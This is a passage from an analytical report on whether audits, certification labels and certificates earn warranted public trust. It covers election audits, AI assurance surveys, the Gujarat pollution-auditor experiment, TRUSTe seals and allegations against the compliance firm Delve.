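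Support for the idea of these audits is easier to find. In a national survey reported by Verified Voting (2025), which campaigns for the audits, 61% of voters wanted them in their state after learning about them and 14% did not. Verified Voting's 2024 research with focus groups and 800 likely voters found that people knew little or nothing about how their state's election systems work but were confident in them anyway (*Bridging the knowledge gap*, 2026). Dalela and colleagues' participants also liked the idea of the audits at first, so officials can't tell from a favourable poll how voters will react to a number like 166.

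### Audit summaries and officials' videos

Officials can show people how an audit works instead of just announcing it. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 Americans in the days before the 2024 election. Some saw a visual summary of a real audit in one jurisdiction, which explained the audit's process, its results or both. A control group saw a visual about recycling.

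Every version raised the share of people confident in that jurisdiction's elections. The version that explained the process in simple steps worked best, and the one about the results worked least well. Confidence in elections elsewhere, including in people's own area, did not change. Independents responded more than supporters of either party. The Elections Group presents these as initial findings and gives no effect sizes.

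Describing the process had a larger effect on confidence than reporting the results, which fits what Jaffe and colleagues found. This is a problem for anyone who wants confidence to track accuracy, because only the results would differ between a right count and a wrong one, and officials could publish the same description of the process in either case.

Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, compared two ways of presenting audits to about 2,400 people who voted in Florida in 2024. Some saw their own county's audit report, and others saw an interactive dashboard for Leon County that includes images of the ballots. The researchers conclude that viewing an audit can raise confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive formats look promising.

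Other experiments have used short videos about election security in general. *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested videos already in use in Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County, working with officials there. More than 8,300 people took part just after the 2022 midterms. The videos raised trust in people's own state elections by an average of 0.12 points on a four-point scale, with effects ranging from 0.07 in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas. The average effect was about a fifth of the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans. In a second experiment, with videos from Virginia and from Maricopa County in Arizona, the effects did not differ significantly by party.

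The video from Maricopa County explained specific safeguards, while Virginia's appealed to patriotism and emotion and gave little information about how officials run elections. The Maricopa video may have done slightly more to reduce belief in fraud, but it was no better at raising trust. People who watched the Virginia video became more trusting without learning much that could justify the added trust.

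Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026), in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, varied one feature of a message at a time:

- Stephen Richer, then the recorder of Maricopa County, gave almost the same explanation in a television interview and in an advertisement. Both raised trust in the county's elections by about 0.27 on a four-point scale.
- A federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission, had made a video that states could rebrand with their own name and map. The state versions raised trust in that state's elections by 0.16 more than the federal version, although they contained the same information.
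- In the San Francisco Bay Area, a video about a few main safeguards raised trust by 0.17, while a video that raced through 48 of them raised it by 0.08. Three posters about election security had no detectable effect.

In the Bay Area, giving viewers more information did not increase their trust, perhaps because they could not absorb so many safeguards. An official trying to persuade people would choose the shorter video, even though it omits safeguards that someone checking the county's security would want to see.

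### Whether the trust lasts, and what happens to turnout

Jaffe and colleagues, Dalela and colleagues, and Gaudette and colleagues measured confidence only in the surveys that contained their experiments. The Elections Group, Case and colleagues, and the 2026 paper by Boudreau and colleagues don't report a later measurement. These results show how people answer minutes after reading or watching something, which may differ from what they believe on election night.

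In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues showed people videos before the 2024 election. Some saw a security video from the Election Assistance Commission, some saw Donald Trump alleging fraud, some saw the security video followed by the fraud video, and some saw an unrelated video. Trust rose after the security video and fell after the fraud video. It also rose among people who saw both, so the reassurance held even when the fraud claims came right after it. A week later, the researchers found no evidence of any of these effects. They recommend repeating the messages, but nobody yet knows whether repetition makes the effect last.

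Cao and Athey, in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, found a longer-lasting effect. In the two weeks before the 2022 midterms, they recruited about 14,000 registered voters by email. Half answered a quiz question about who oversees elections and then read that both parties take part, so neither can alter the outcome alone. A correct answer gave them a chance to win a $20 gift card. The other half read general information about the midterms. The message raised the share who fully trusted the outcome by about 5 percentage points, and a follow-up survey suggested the effect persisted over a month.

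The quiz may have made people pay more attention than a video would, which could explain why the effect lasted longer. About 12% of the people assigned to the message left the survey, compared with less than 1% of the others. If sceptics were more likely to leave, the results would overstate the message's effect on trust. Cao and Athey repeated the analysis under extreme assumptions about the missing people and still found a rise in trust.

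Cao and Athey also checked official records of who voted. Turnout was 58.5% among people assigned to the message and 60.0% among the others, a drop of about 1.4 points after adjustments. The drop was concentrated among Republicans who did not see Democrats as a major threat to their way of life, whose turnout was 59.5% with the message and 66.1% without it. Cao and Athey suggest that these Republicans felt less need to vote because they became less worried about the other side and more confident that their own party would win.

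The overall drop is small and only just statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating. Gaudette and colleagues found no change when they asked people whether they intended to vote, but a question about intentions could easily miss an effect like this one. If the drop is real, even accurate reassurance can reduce participation.

### What persuades people and what makes an audit strong

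Voters can see whether officials publish an audit's results, who did the checking and what share of the ballots they examined, but not how likely the audit is to catch a wrong winner. All three are sensible things to look for, but an audit can look good on them and still be weak.

Publication is the most useful of the three, because outsiders can't check an audit whose results are secret. The public's strongest preference therefore fits the principle that officials should give voters evidence. But publishing the results does not fix a bad audit. Cyber Ninjas, for example, published its report.

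An outside auditor may have less reason to hide mistakes than the officials who ran the election, but still needs a sound method. Going only by who did the work, the Republicans in Jaffe and colleagues' experiment would have favored the Cyber Ninjas review over the hand count by Georgia's county workers.

The audited share is the most misleading of the three. Checking more ballots never weakens an audit, but the share checked is a poor measure of its strength. Suppose a town casts 6,800 ballots and the machines report a lead of 20 votes. If the machines gave the winner ten of the loser's votes, the race was really a tie. A check of a random 10% of the ballots would miss all ten errors about 35% of the time. Most people would probably trust that audit more than the one in Dalela and colleagues' Kenyan example, where auditors would check about 0.001% of the ballots and a wrong winner would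 have at most a 1% chance of passing.

The six features in the conjoint experiment did not include a random draw, secure storage of the ballots or a rule for what happens when the evidence is weak. Voters might value these if someone explained them, but the experiment didn't test this. An official could satisfy every preference it did find by hiring a contractor, checking 10% of the ballots, posting the results and stopping there regardless of the outcome. An AI company could do much the same by publishing a long report from an outside firm that had run thousands of badly chosen tests.

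Designers should therefore settle the audit's method before working on making it persuasive. Publishing the sample and calculations, inviting observers from every party, and explaining the sample size would make a strong audit more convincing without weakening it. Checking extra ballots may also be worthwhile where it is cheap. It would be a mistake to hire a contractor only because voters like contractors, and doing so might lower confidence among Democrats.

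None of these experiments varied the audit's accuracy. Jaffe and colleagues varied the errors that audits found, and Dalela and colleagues varied the sample size along with the winner's lead while keeping the risk limit at 1%. No group of participants saw an audit that would probably have missed a wrong winner.

Jacovi and Miller's proposed test for warranted trust in AI would fill this gap. Researchers could describe two public audits of the same size, run by the same kind of firm. In one, auditors would draw ballots at random and keep going until the evidence was strong. In the other, officials would pick the boxes themselves and stop on a fixed date. If people trusted both equally, their confidence would not depend on the quality of the audit. Case and colleagues plan to test next whether the effect on confidence depends on the quality of the audit report. That test is similar, but a well-written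 report can describe a poor audit.

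## Surveys and experiments on trust in AI audits

There are fewer experiments on AI audits than on election audits, and they are more recent. A survey experiment with 3,002 people, which researchers presented at a conference in 2026, tested audits directly. It included a conjoint experiment, the method Jaffe and colleagues used to compare imaginary counties. Having audits helped companies, but people valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. The researchers' summary gives no effect sizes, so a self-audit may help a company almost as much as an external audit or hardly at all.

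People have good reason to discount self-audits, since the company has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment, and even to direct testing by the government. They also cite research finding that, in several industries, audits made companies' claims more credible than self-reporting did. But the audit firms accused of rubber-stamping reports for Delve's customers were also external.

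### Labels and certificates

Few customers will read an audit report, but many may see a label saying that a system passed. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people about such labels and then surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services, and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned it.

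Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. The study had no control group, so some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Auditors award this label after checking 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The reliability criteria include keeping the service running, but the label does not measure how often an AI system is right. A diagnostic system could therefore earn it by protecting patients' data well, even if it missed many diseases. Median trust still rose for every use in the survey, including medical diagnosis. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 55% of survey respondents agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, but 81% would prefer a system that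 had it.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments that randomly assigned who saw a label. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that uses an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a simple label certifying the system as trustworthy, and in the second experiment others saw one that also listed seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. The third experiment used the detailed label and added university admissions, music and television series. The table shows how much each label raised average answers on seven-point scales, compared with no label.

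| Experiment and label | Participants | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second, simple label | 232 in all | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second, detailed label | 232 in all | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third, detailed label | 846 | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The last row of effects is more reliable than the third, although the third looks impressive. The first two experiments recruited volunteers through social media and direct messages, mostly in Germany, while the third used a sample that resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Even in that sample, the label had a large effect for something that consisted of a small picture and a paragraph of text. The effect was about the same for high and low stakes, whereas Scharowski and colleagues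 had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

In the second experiment, the list of requirements raised trust in the system's competence by about half a point more than the simple label did. The list included what the certifier was supposed to look for, but not how the certifier tested for it or how often systems failed, so a careless certifier could print the same list.

Labelling one system also lowered trust in another that had no label. In the third experiment, everyone rated two systems in turn. People who saw no labels rated the competence of the two almost equally, at 4.27 and 4.21. People who saw a label on the first system rated it at 5.06 and the unlabelled second system at 3.92. This gap of more than a point came mostly from higher trust in the first system and partly from lower trust in the second.

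People are right to trust unlabelled systems less if certifiers label only sound ones. But if certifiers label any company that pays, a careful company that refuses to pay will lose trust to a careless one that does. Participants could not tell which was happening. In the third experiment, they read beside every label that a specialised foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts checked the system, so trusting it was reasonable. No group saw a label that a company had given itself, or one awarded by a certifier that had read only the company's own paperwork. De Almeida and colleagues did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

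### Whether "certified" is enough

A UK government unit commissioned Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) to find out how much the public needs to hear about the checks on an AI product. The 35 participants each joined two focus groups, a week apart. For most of them, knowing that a product was certified was enough to build trust. They compared AI certificates to the British Lion mark on eggs and to a regulator's approval of financial firms, though they weren't sure how the regulator evaluates a firm.

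Participants cared more about who issued a certificate than about the process behind it, and they wanted the issuer to be an expert body that does not profit from AI. Of three kinds of certificate, they liked the one for a "certified AI company" least, because they assumed the company would then check its own products. They didn't need to know about any checks before using facial recognition to unlock a phone. But a certificate did not overcome their fears about self-driving cars, and many wanted to see other people use the cars first.

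The groups also found "safety testing" and "risk assessment" the most reassuring terms and "audit" moderately reassuring. "Bias audit" and "formal verification" reassured them little because they sounded like jargon. In computing, formal verification usually means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which is about as strict as a check can be, while a risk assessment may involve no more than filling in a form. How reassuring a term sounded therefore had little to do with how strict the check was.

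Thirty-five people are too few to show what share of the public thinks this way, but their answers explain why a label can work so well. Participants had little time or desire to study the checks behind everyday products. Any requests for more detail about AI checks usually came after a long discussion, and participants already used products such as Alexa without that detail. Thinks Insight & Strategy therefore advises promoting who did the checking rather than what they did. Relying on the certifier's name is reasonable for customers if someone competent oversees the certifier. Otherwise, a well-regarded certifier could keep the public's trust long after its checks had become worthless.

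Companies may gain trust even if nobody has checked them. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked people to rate short descriptions of imaginary companies. People trusted a company more if it followed national or international standards rather than only its own standards. Reliability and the quality of the training data mattered less, and Prissé and colleagues suggest that people assumed the technology worked well enough for their needs. Participants read only that the company "adheres" to the standards, with no mention of an audit.

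### What patients notice on a medical AI label

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) came closest to testing whether the quality of an audit matters. In its experiment, 340 US patients compared 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. For each pair, they chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed a device's chance of being chosen. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from chance.

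| Feature of the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, rather than no mention of it | +19 | +13 |
| High accuracy, rather than low | +17 | +15 |
| Oversight by the patient's doctor, rather than no mention of it | +16 | +18 |
| Benefits over usual care, rather than no mention of them | +14 | +16 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in, rather than unless they opt out | +9 | +11 |
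| Endorsement by medical experts, rather than no mention of it | +7 | +9 |
| External validation, rather than internal | +3 | +4 |
| Proactive safety auditing, rather than reactive | 0* | +1* |

Patients trusted the device more when its label reported high accuracy. They gave much less weight to how the device was tested, although the reliability of an accuracy figure depends on the test. In external validation, developers test a model on patients from somewhere other than where they built it, which can expose failures that an internal test misses. External validation raised trust by only 3 points. If the effects simply add up, a device with high accuracy in an internal test would have a trust advantage of about 14 points over one with low accuracy in an external test.

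Regulatory approval had about as much influence as accuracy, so approval could roughly make up for a poor accuracy figure. In a second experiment, patients rated four labels one at a time. Those who read that a regulator had approved the device reported fewer doubts about it and less need for a second opinion. This saves time if the regulator is careful, but otherwise patients may skip a second opinion that would have caught a mistake.

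The small effect of external validation does not prove that patients would be indifferent to a worthless test. The researchers suggest that phrases such as "tested and evaluated" and "device will be audited" may have reassured patients that basic protections were in place. The instructions also said that the patient's own doctor had recommended the device. Patients were choosing between two respectable-sounding procedures, and neither label described a device that its developer had barely tested.

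Both official approval and high accuracy raised trust more among patients with high health literacy than among those with low health literacy. Approval raised trust by 25 points in the high-literacy group and 14 in the low-literacy group, while high accuracy raised it by 22 and 11. Helping people understand labels may therefore make them respond more to good evidence, but also to official approval that they can't check.

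Like these patients, the voters whom Jaffe and colleagues surveyed responded to features they could easily understand, but here too nobody tested whether they could recognise an audit that was likely to miss a wrong winner. In Dalela and colleagues' election experiment, participants mistook an adequate sample for a weak one.

### Whom people trust to judge safety

Polls show strong support for independent checks but much less agreement about who should make the final judgment. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 US adults, 89% supported requiring an independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. Only 9% thought the regulations AI companies propose for their own industry are mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they are mainly meant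 to benefit the companies.

Verasight also asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if a particular Anthropic model was safe. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Respondents could not choose an independent auditor, so the result doesn't conflict with the polling that Brundage and colleagues cite, in which people preferred independent experts to the government.

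The 56% also affects how to interpret the 89%. The shares for and against independent review add up to 100%, so the published results include no undecided group. Many of the people who supported a review may not have known who should carry it out or what it should involve. Their support can still be reasonable, just as someone can sensibly want a bridge inspected without knowing how to inspect one, but it gives a government little guidance about what to require.

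Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. When asked how important it is that a responsible body monitors and oversees the most capable AI systems, 78% answered 6 or more out of 10, and 48% answered 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among the institutions listed, multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular, ahead of private firms and the US government.

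Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have firmly believed that none of the institutions deserved their trust. Running an AI system is also different from auditing one. Someone might be happy for a private firm to operate a system as long as an outside body audits it, and answers to this question could not show that.

The preference for cooperation between countries extends beyond the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries and found that people generally preferred public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies, and international approaches to national ones.

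These polls measure trust in types of institution, not in the quality of their work. A person who answered "the US government" might trust a government agency equally whether it tested a model thoroughly or just read the developer's report. A government could use the polls to choose an auditor that people are willing to believe, but not to learn whether people would stop believing it if its audits were poor.

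### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports comparing a rigorous audit with an empty one, or shows whether trust falls when people learn that an audit was weak. A Dutch experiment on financial audits came a little closer. In it, 108 people read about the audit of an imaginary company. They thought the company's accounts were more reliable, and were more willing to invest, when senior auditors had been heavily involved. Senior involvement is only a rough sign of quality, but the result suggests that people without professional training can respond to details of an auditor's work when they see them.

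A similar experiment on AI could use an imaginary chatbot that gives advice about medicines. Researchers would tell everyone that half of such chatbots are safe, then divide people at random into three groups:

- The first group reads that nobody has audited the chatbot.
- The second reads that it passed a rigorous audit. The auditor chose the test questions, tested the version on sale and was free to publish a bad result.
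- The third reads that it passed a weak audit. The company chose the questions, supplied an older version and could keep a bad result secret.

The second and third groups would see the same certificate from the same auditor. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the chatbot is safe, from 0 to 100%.

To establish the correct answers, the researchers could give the rigorous audit the pass rates of the imaginary Regime B and the weak audit those of the laxer Regime A. The correct answers would then be 50% with no audit, 89% after the rigorous audit and 54% after the weak one. If the rigorous-audit and weak-audit groups both answered about 80%, they would be responding to the certificate regardless of the audit's rigor, and the weak audit would be giving false assurance.

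Researchers could show half of each audited group the pass rates and the other half only the descriptions. If people gave sensible answers only when they saw the rates, they could use good evidence about an auditor but could not recognise poor methods themselves. Publishing an auditor's error rates would then help more than publishing a long account of its procedures. The researchers could also vary the look of the report. If a famous name and a glossy design raised trust more than a rigorous method did, companies would have a reason to spend money on design.

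Such an experiment would not need to be very large. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, trust in high-stakes systems had a standard deviation of about 31 points on a 100-point scale. If the estimates varied as much, two groups of about 600 people each would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The correct answers for the two audits differ by 35 points, so the experiment could detect an effect even if people noticed only a small part of the difference in quality.

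To see whether trust falls, the researchers could give another group only the certificate, ask for an estimate, then reveal that the audit was weak and ask again. These people should lower their estimates to about 54%. If their estimates stayed well above that, the certificate would have kept some of its effect after people learned the audit was weak. Paying people a bonus for relying on safe chatbots and penalizing them for relying on unsafe ones would discourage careless answers. A second survey a week later would also be worthwhile, since the effects of Boudreau and colleagues' election-security videos had disappeared by then.

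## Tests of the auditors themselves

People who see a certificate tend to rely on the issuer's name, which is reasonable only if the issuer reports truthfully. Researchers can test whether it does with a back-check, in which a second party repeats the measurement soon afterwards and compares the results.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, industrial plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator.

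The scheme's rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

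The experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
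- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of plants from both groups. The auditors had not been warned that plants under the usual system might be visited.

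At plants under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Auditors also reported 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% in the back-checks. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-check readings would have clustered in that range too. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously low.

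The table combines all the pollutants. The last two rows follow from the first two if the back-checks are correct.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | about 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | about 61.5% |
| False compliance (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported as compliant | at least 65% | at least 14% |
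| Chance that a reading reported as compliant really was | at most 66% | at most 92% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. The two systems closely resemble the imaginary audit regimes in the first section, which passed 80% and 10% of unsafe developers. Under the usual system, a favourable report raised the chance that a reading was within the limit from 56% to at most 66%.

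Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch with a back-check doesn't prove that an auditor lied. But this variation alone should produce errors in both directions, and the auditors' errors were heavily skewed towards compliance.

Audit firms reported more truthfully to the regulator when the plants they audited no longer hired them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

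### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no detectable change. A few very dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the result. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the overall effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

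The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the share was under 10%, so an owner slightly over the limit risked little if the auditor reported honestly.

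Over the two years, auditors under the new system reported compliance 15 percentage points less often than the others, even though their plants ended up cleaner. Public confidence based on the audit reports alone would therefore have been lower for the cleaner plants. An AI regulator that introduces stricter audits should expect a similar period in which the published results look worse because they have become more accurate.

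### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

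When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the usual system. This comparison over time is only suggestive, because something else may have changed at the start of that year. There is also tentative evidence that auditors at plants under the usual system became more accurate after a recent back-check of one of their clients.

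Adding government inspections seems to have achieved less. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results from a second part of the project, which roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants from two to four a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and the threat of punishment.

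The audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300. They caution that two years may be too short to reveal all the problems, since the back-checkers could eventually start colluding with the auditors. Better auditors also can't report on plants that avoid the audit. Around 30% of plants submitted none in a given year, although the law required one, and there are signs that these included especially dirty plants under the usual system.

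### Website seals and adverse selection

A related problem is that the companies that seek a voluntary certificate may be the ones with the most to hide. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, as did many little-known sites.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's member list with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a firm that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that address received. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers and looked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

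Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those TRUSTe had certified were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the rest (13,148 of 528,457). A visitor who knew these figures should therefore have trusted a site slightly less on seeing TRUSTe's seal.

Economists call this adverse selection. For example, people who expect to have accidents have more reason to buy generous car insurance. A famous retailer gains little from a trust seal because shoppers already know it, but an unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses may gain a lot. If the certifier checks carefully, the unknown site won't get the seal. If the certifier mostly accepts what applicants say about themselves, the sites that most need a better reputation will be the most eager to pay for a seal.

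Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can keep people's trust for a time because some people learn slowly, so an early group of reputable members can lend credibility to worse ones that join later. TRUSTe's history fits this account. None of the 28 sites on its January 1998 list was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its January 2006 list were. The test is imperfect because Edelman had to judge even the sites on the oldest lists by their recent behaviour.

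The study shows that worse sites were more likely to have the seal, but it can't show that the seal made any site worse. One innocent explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran more complicated websites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe, as an accreditation programme, would err in the other direction. TRUSTe said that, of four certified sites Edelman had singled out, two had left the programme, one was listed as a member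 only because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two departed sites had held its seal for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight, though their practices had been bad all along. The database error had also put several sister sites on the list, some for 17 months or longer.

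TRUSTe was right that the two organisations were measuring different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so some of the 50 sites may have met its standards for a seal. But visitors were unlikely to know those standards, and TRUSTe also had a poor record on privacy itself. In 2004 it investigated complaints about a company called Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people, contrary to its own privacy policy. TRUSTe replied that it had publicly expelled Gratis before the attorney general sued.

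Only 3 of the 287 sites certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, were untrustworthy (1%), although with so few sites the difference from the 2.5% average could be chance. Applicants had to belong to a local chapter of the Better Business Bureau, a business-standards group, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. This took time, and a backlog built up. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these privacy certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its more popular seal, with about 50,000 members, involved less scrutiny, and Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy.

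### The allegations against Delve

Technology companies get security certificates through a market much like Gujarat's usual system, in which the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. In March 2026, the compliance start-up Delve, whose customers include AI companies, faced accusations that this market had failed in its case. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the original account, was written by an anonymous author whose employer was a Delve customer and who worked with people at other customers.

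DeepDelver describes buying a SOC 2 data-protection report, which an accounting firm has to sign, through Delve. Delve asked for $15,000, then agreed to $6,000 and added a second certificate and a test of the customer's defences. Its platform offered forms already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also produced a public page listing the customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. When the customer worried that this would not pass an audit, Delve's staff replied that no client had ever failed one. The clients they mentioned most often included the AI start-ups Lovable and Bland.

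In December 2025, an email told a few hundred Delve customers that their audit reports were in a spreadsheet anyone could open. According to IANS's summary of the analysis that followed, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, down to the grammatical errors. All 259 reports of the more demanding type, which covers a company's controls over a period of time, had the same auditor's conclusion word for word, with the same word missing. DeepDelver also alleges that the platform wrote conclusions before the auditors had done any independent review, and that over 99% of clients in the previous six months used one of two audit firms.

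Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and are solely responsible for the final reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor. In a later statement, Delve accused DeepDelver of using fabricated claims and taking data out of context. Delve's founders called the episode a cyberattack by "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*.

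After Delve denied the allegations, the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights noted that they remained unproven. The start-up investor Y Combinator did remove Delve from its public directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". The removal suggests that Y Combinator no longer wanted to be associated with Delve, but it doesn't suggest that the reports were false.

The matching text does not by itself show that the auditors skipped their tests, because auditors use standard wording for their opinions and honest reports on different companies may share whole paragraphs. A repeated typing error shows that the reports came from one template that nobody proofread, but not whether anyone tested the controls. The alleged board minutes are more serious, because no template can explain a record of a meeting that did not happen. Somebody would have to see the auditors' notes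 on their tests, or retest the controls at a random sample of the 494 companies, to settle the question.

Delve made a similar offer in *Delve announces changes and new customer support measures*, promising to connect any customer who asks with an independent auditor for a free second audit. This could help individual customers, but it is not a back-check of the original auditors, because customers with weak security have the least reason to ask and Delve makes the introduction.

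Some Delve customers may have been secure all along. Scape, one of those customers, states in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security measures exist and work independently of Delve, and it treats the quality of the verification as a separate question. If its security measures do work, Scape is trustworthy but has lost its means of proving it.

AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that accounting firms in the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' programme must have another accountant review their practice every three years. The institute has also issued guidance for these reviewers on the risks of high-volume SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Such a review can reveal missing paperwork and poor methods, but well-made false evidence may mislead a reviewer who relies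 on the auditor's files. Gujarat's back-checkers, by contrast, went to the plant and took a new sample.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The American standard for SOC 2 work, which DeepDelver cites, requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact means that only the evidence influences the auditor's conclusion, and independence in appearance means that a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have no reason to doubt this.

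Independence in fact and independence in appearance don't always go together. An auditor who owns shares in a client may still judge it honestly, and would then be independent in fact but not in appearance. Another auditor may have no shares, relatives or other visible ties at the company, but soften a report for fear of losing next year's contract. That auditor would look independent to anyone who didn't know how much the contract mattered.

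The distinction resembles the one between trustworthiness and trust, but appearance here depends on what a reasonable and informed observer would think, not on public opinion. The public might trust an auditor whose conflicts of interest it doesn't know about, and a partisan might reject an auditor who has no conflicts.

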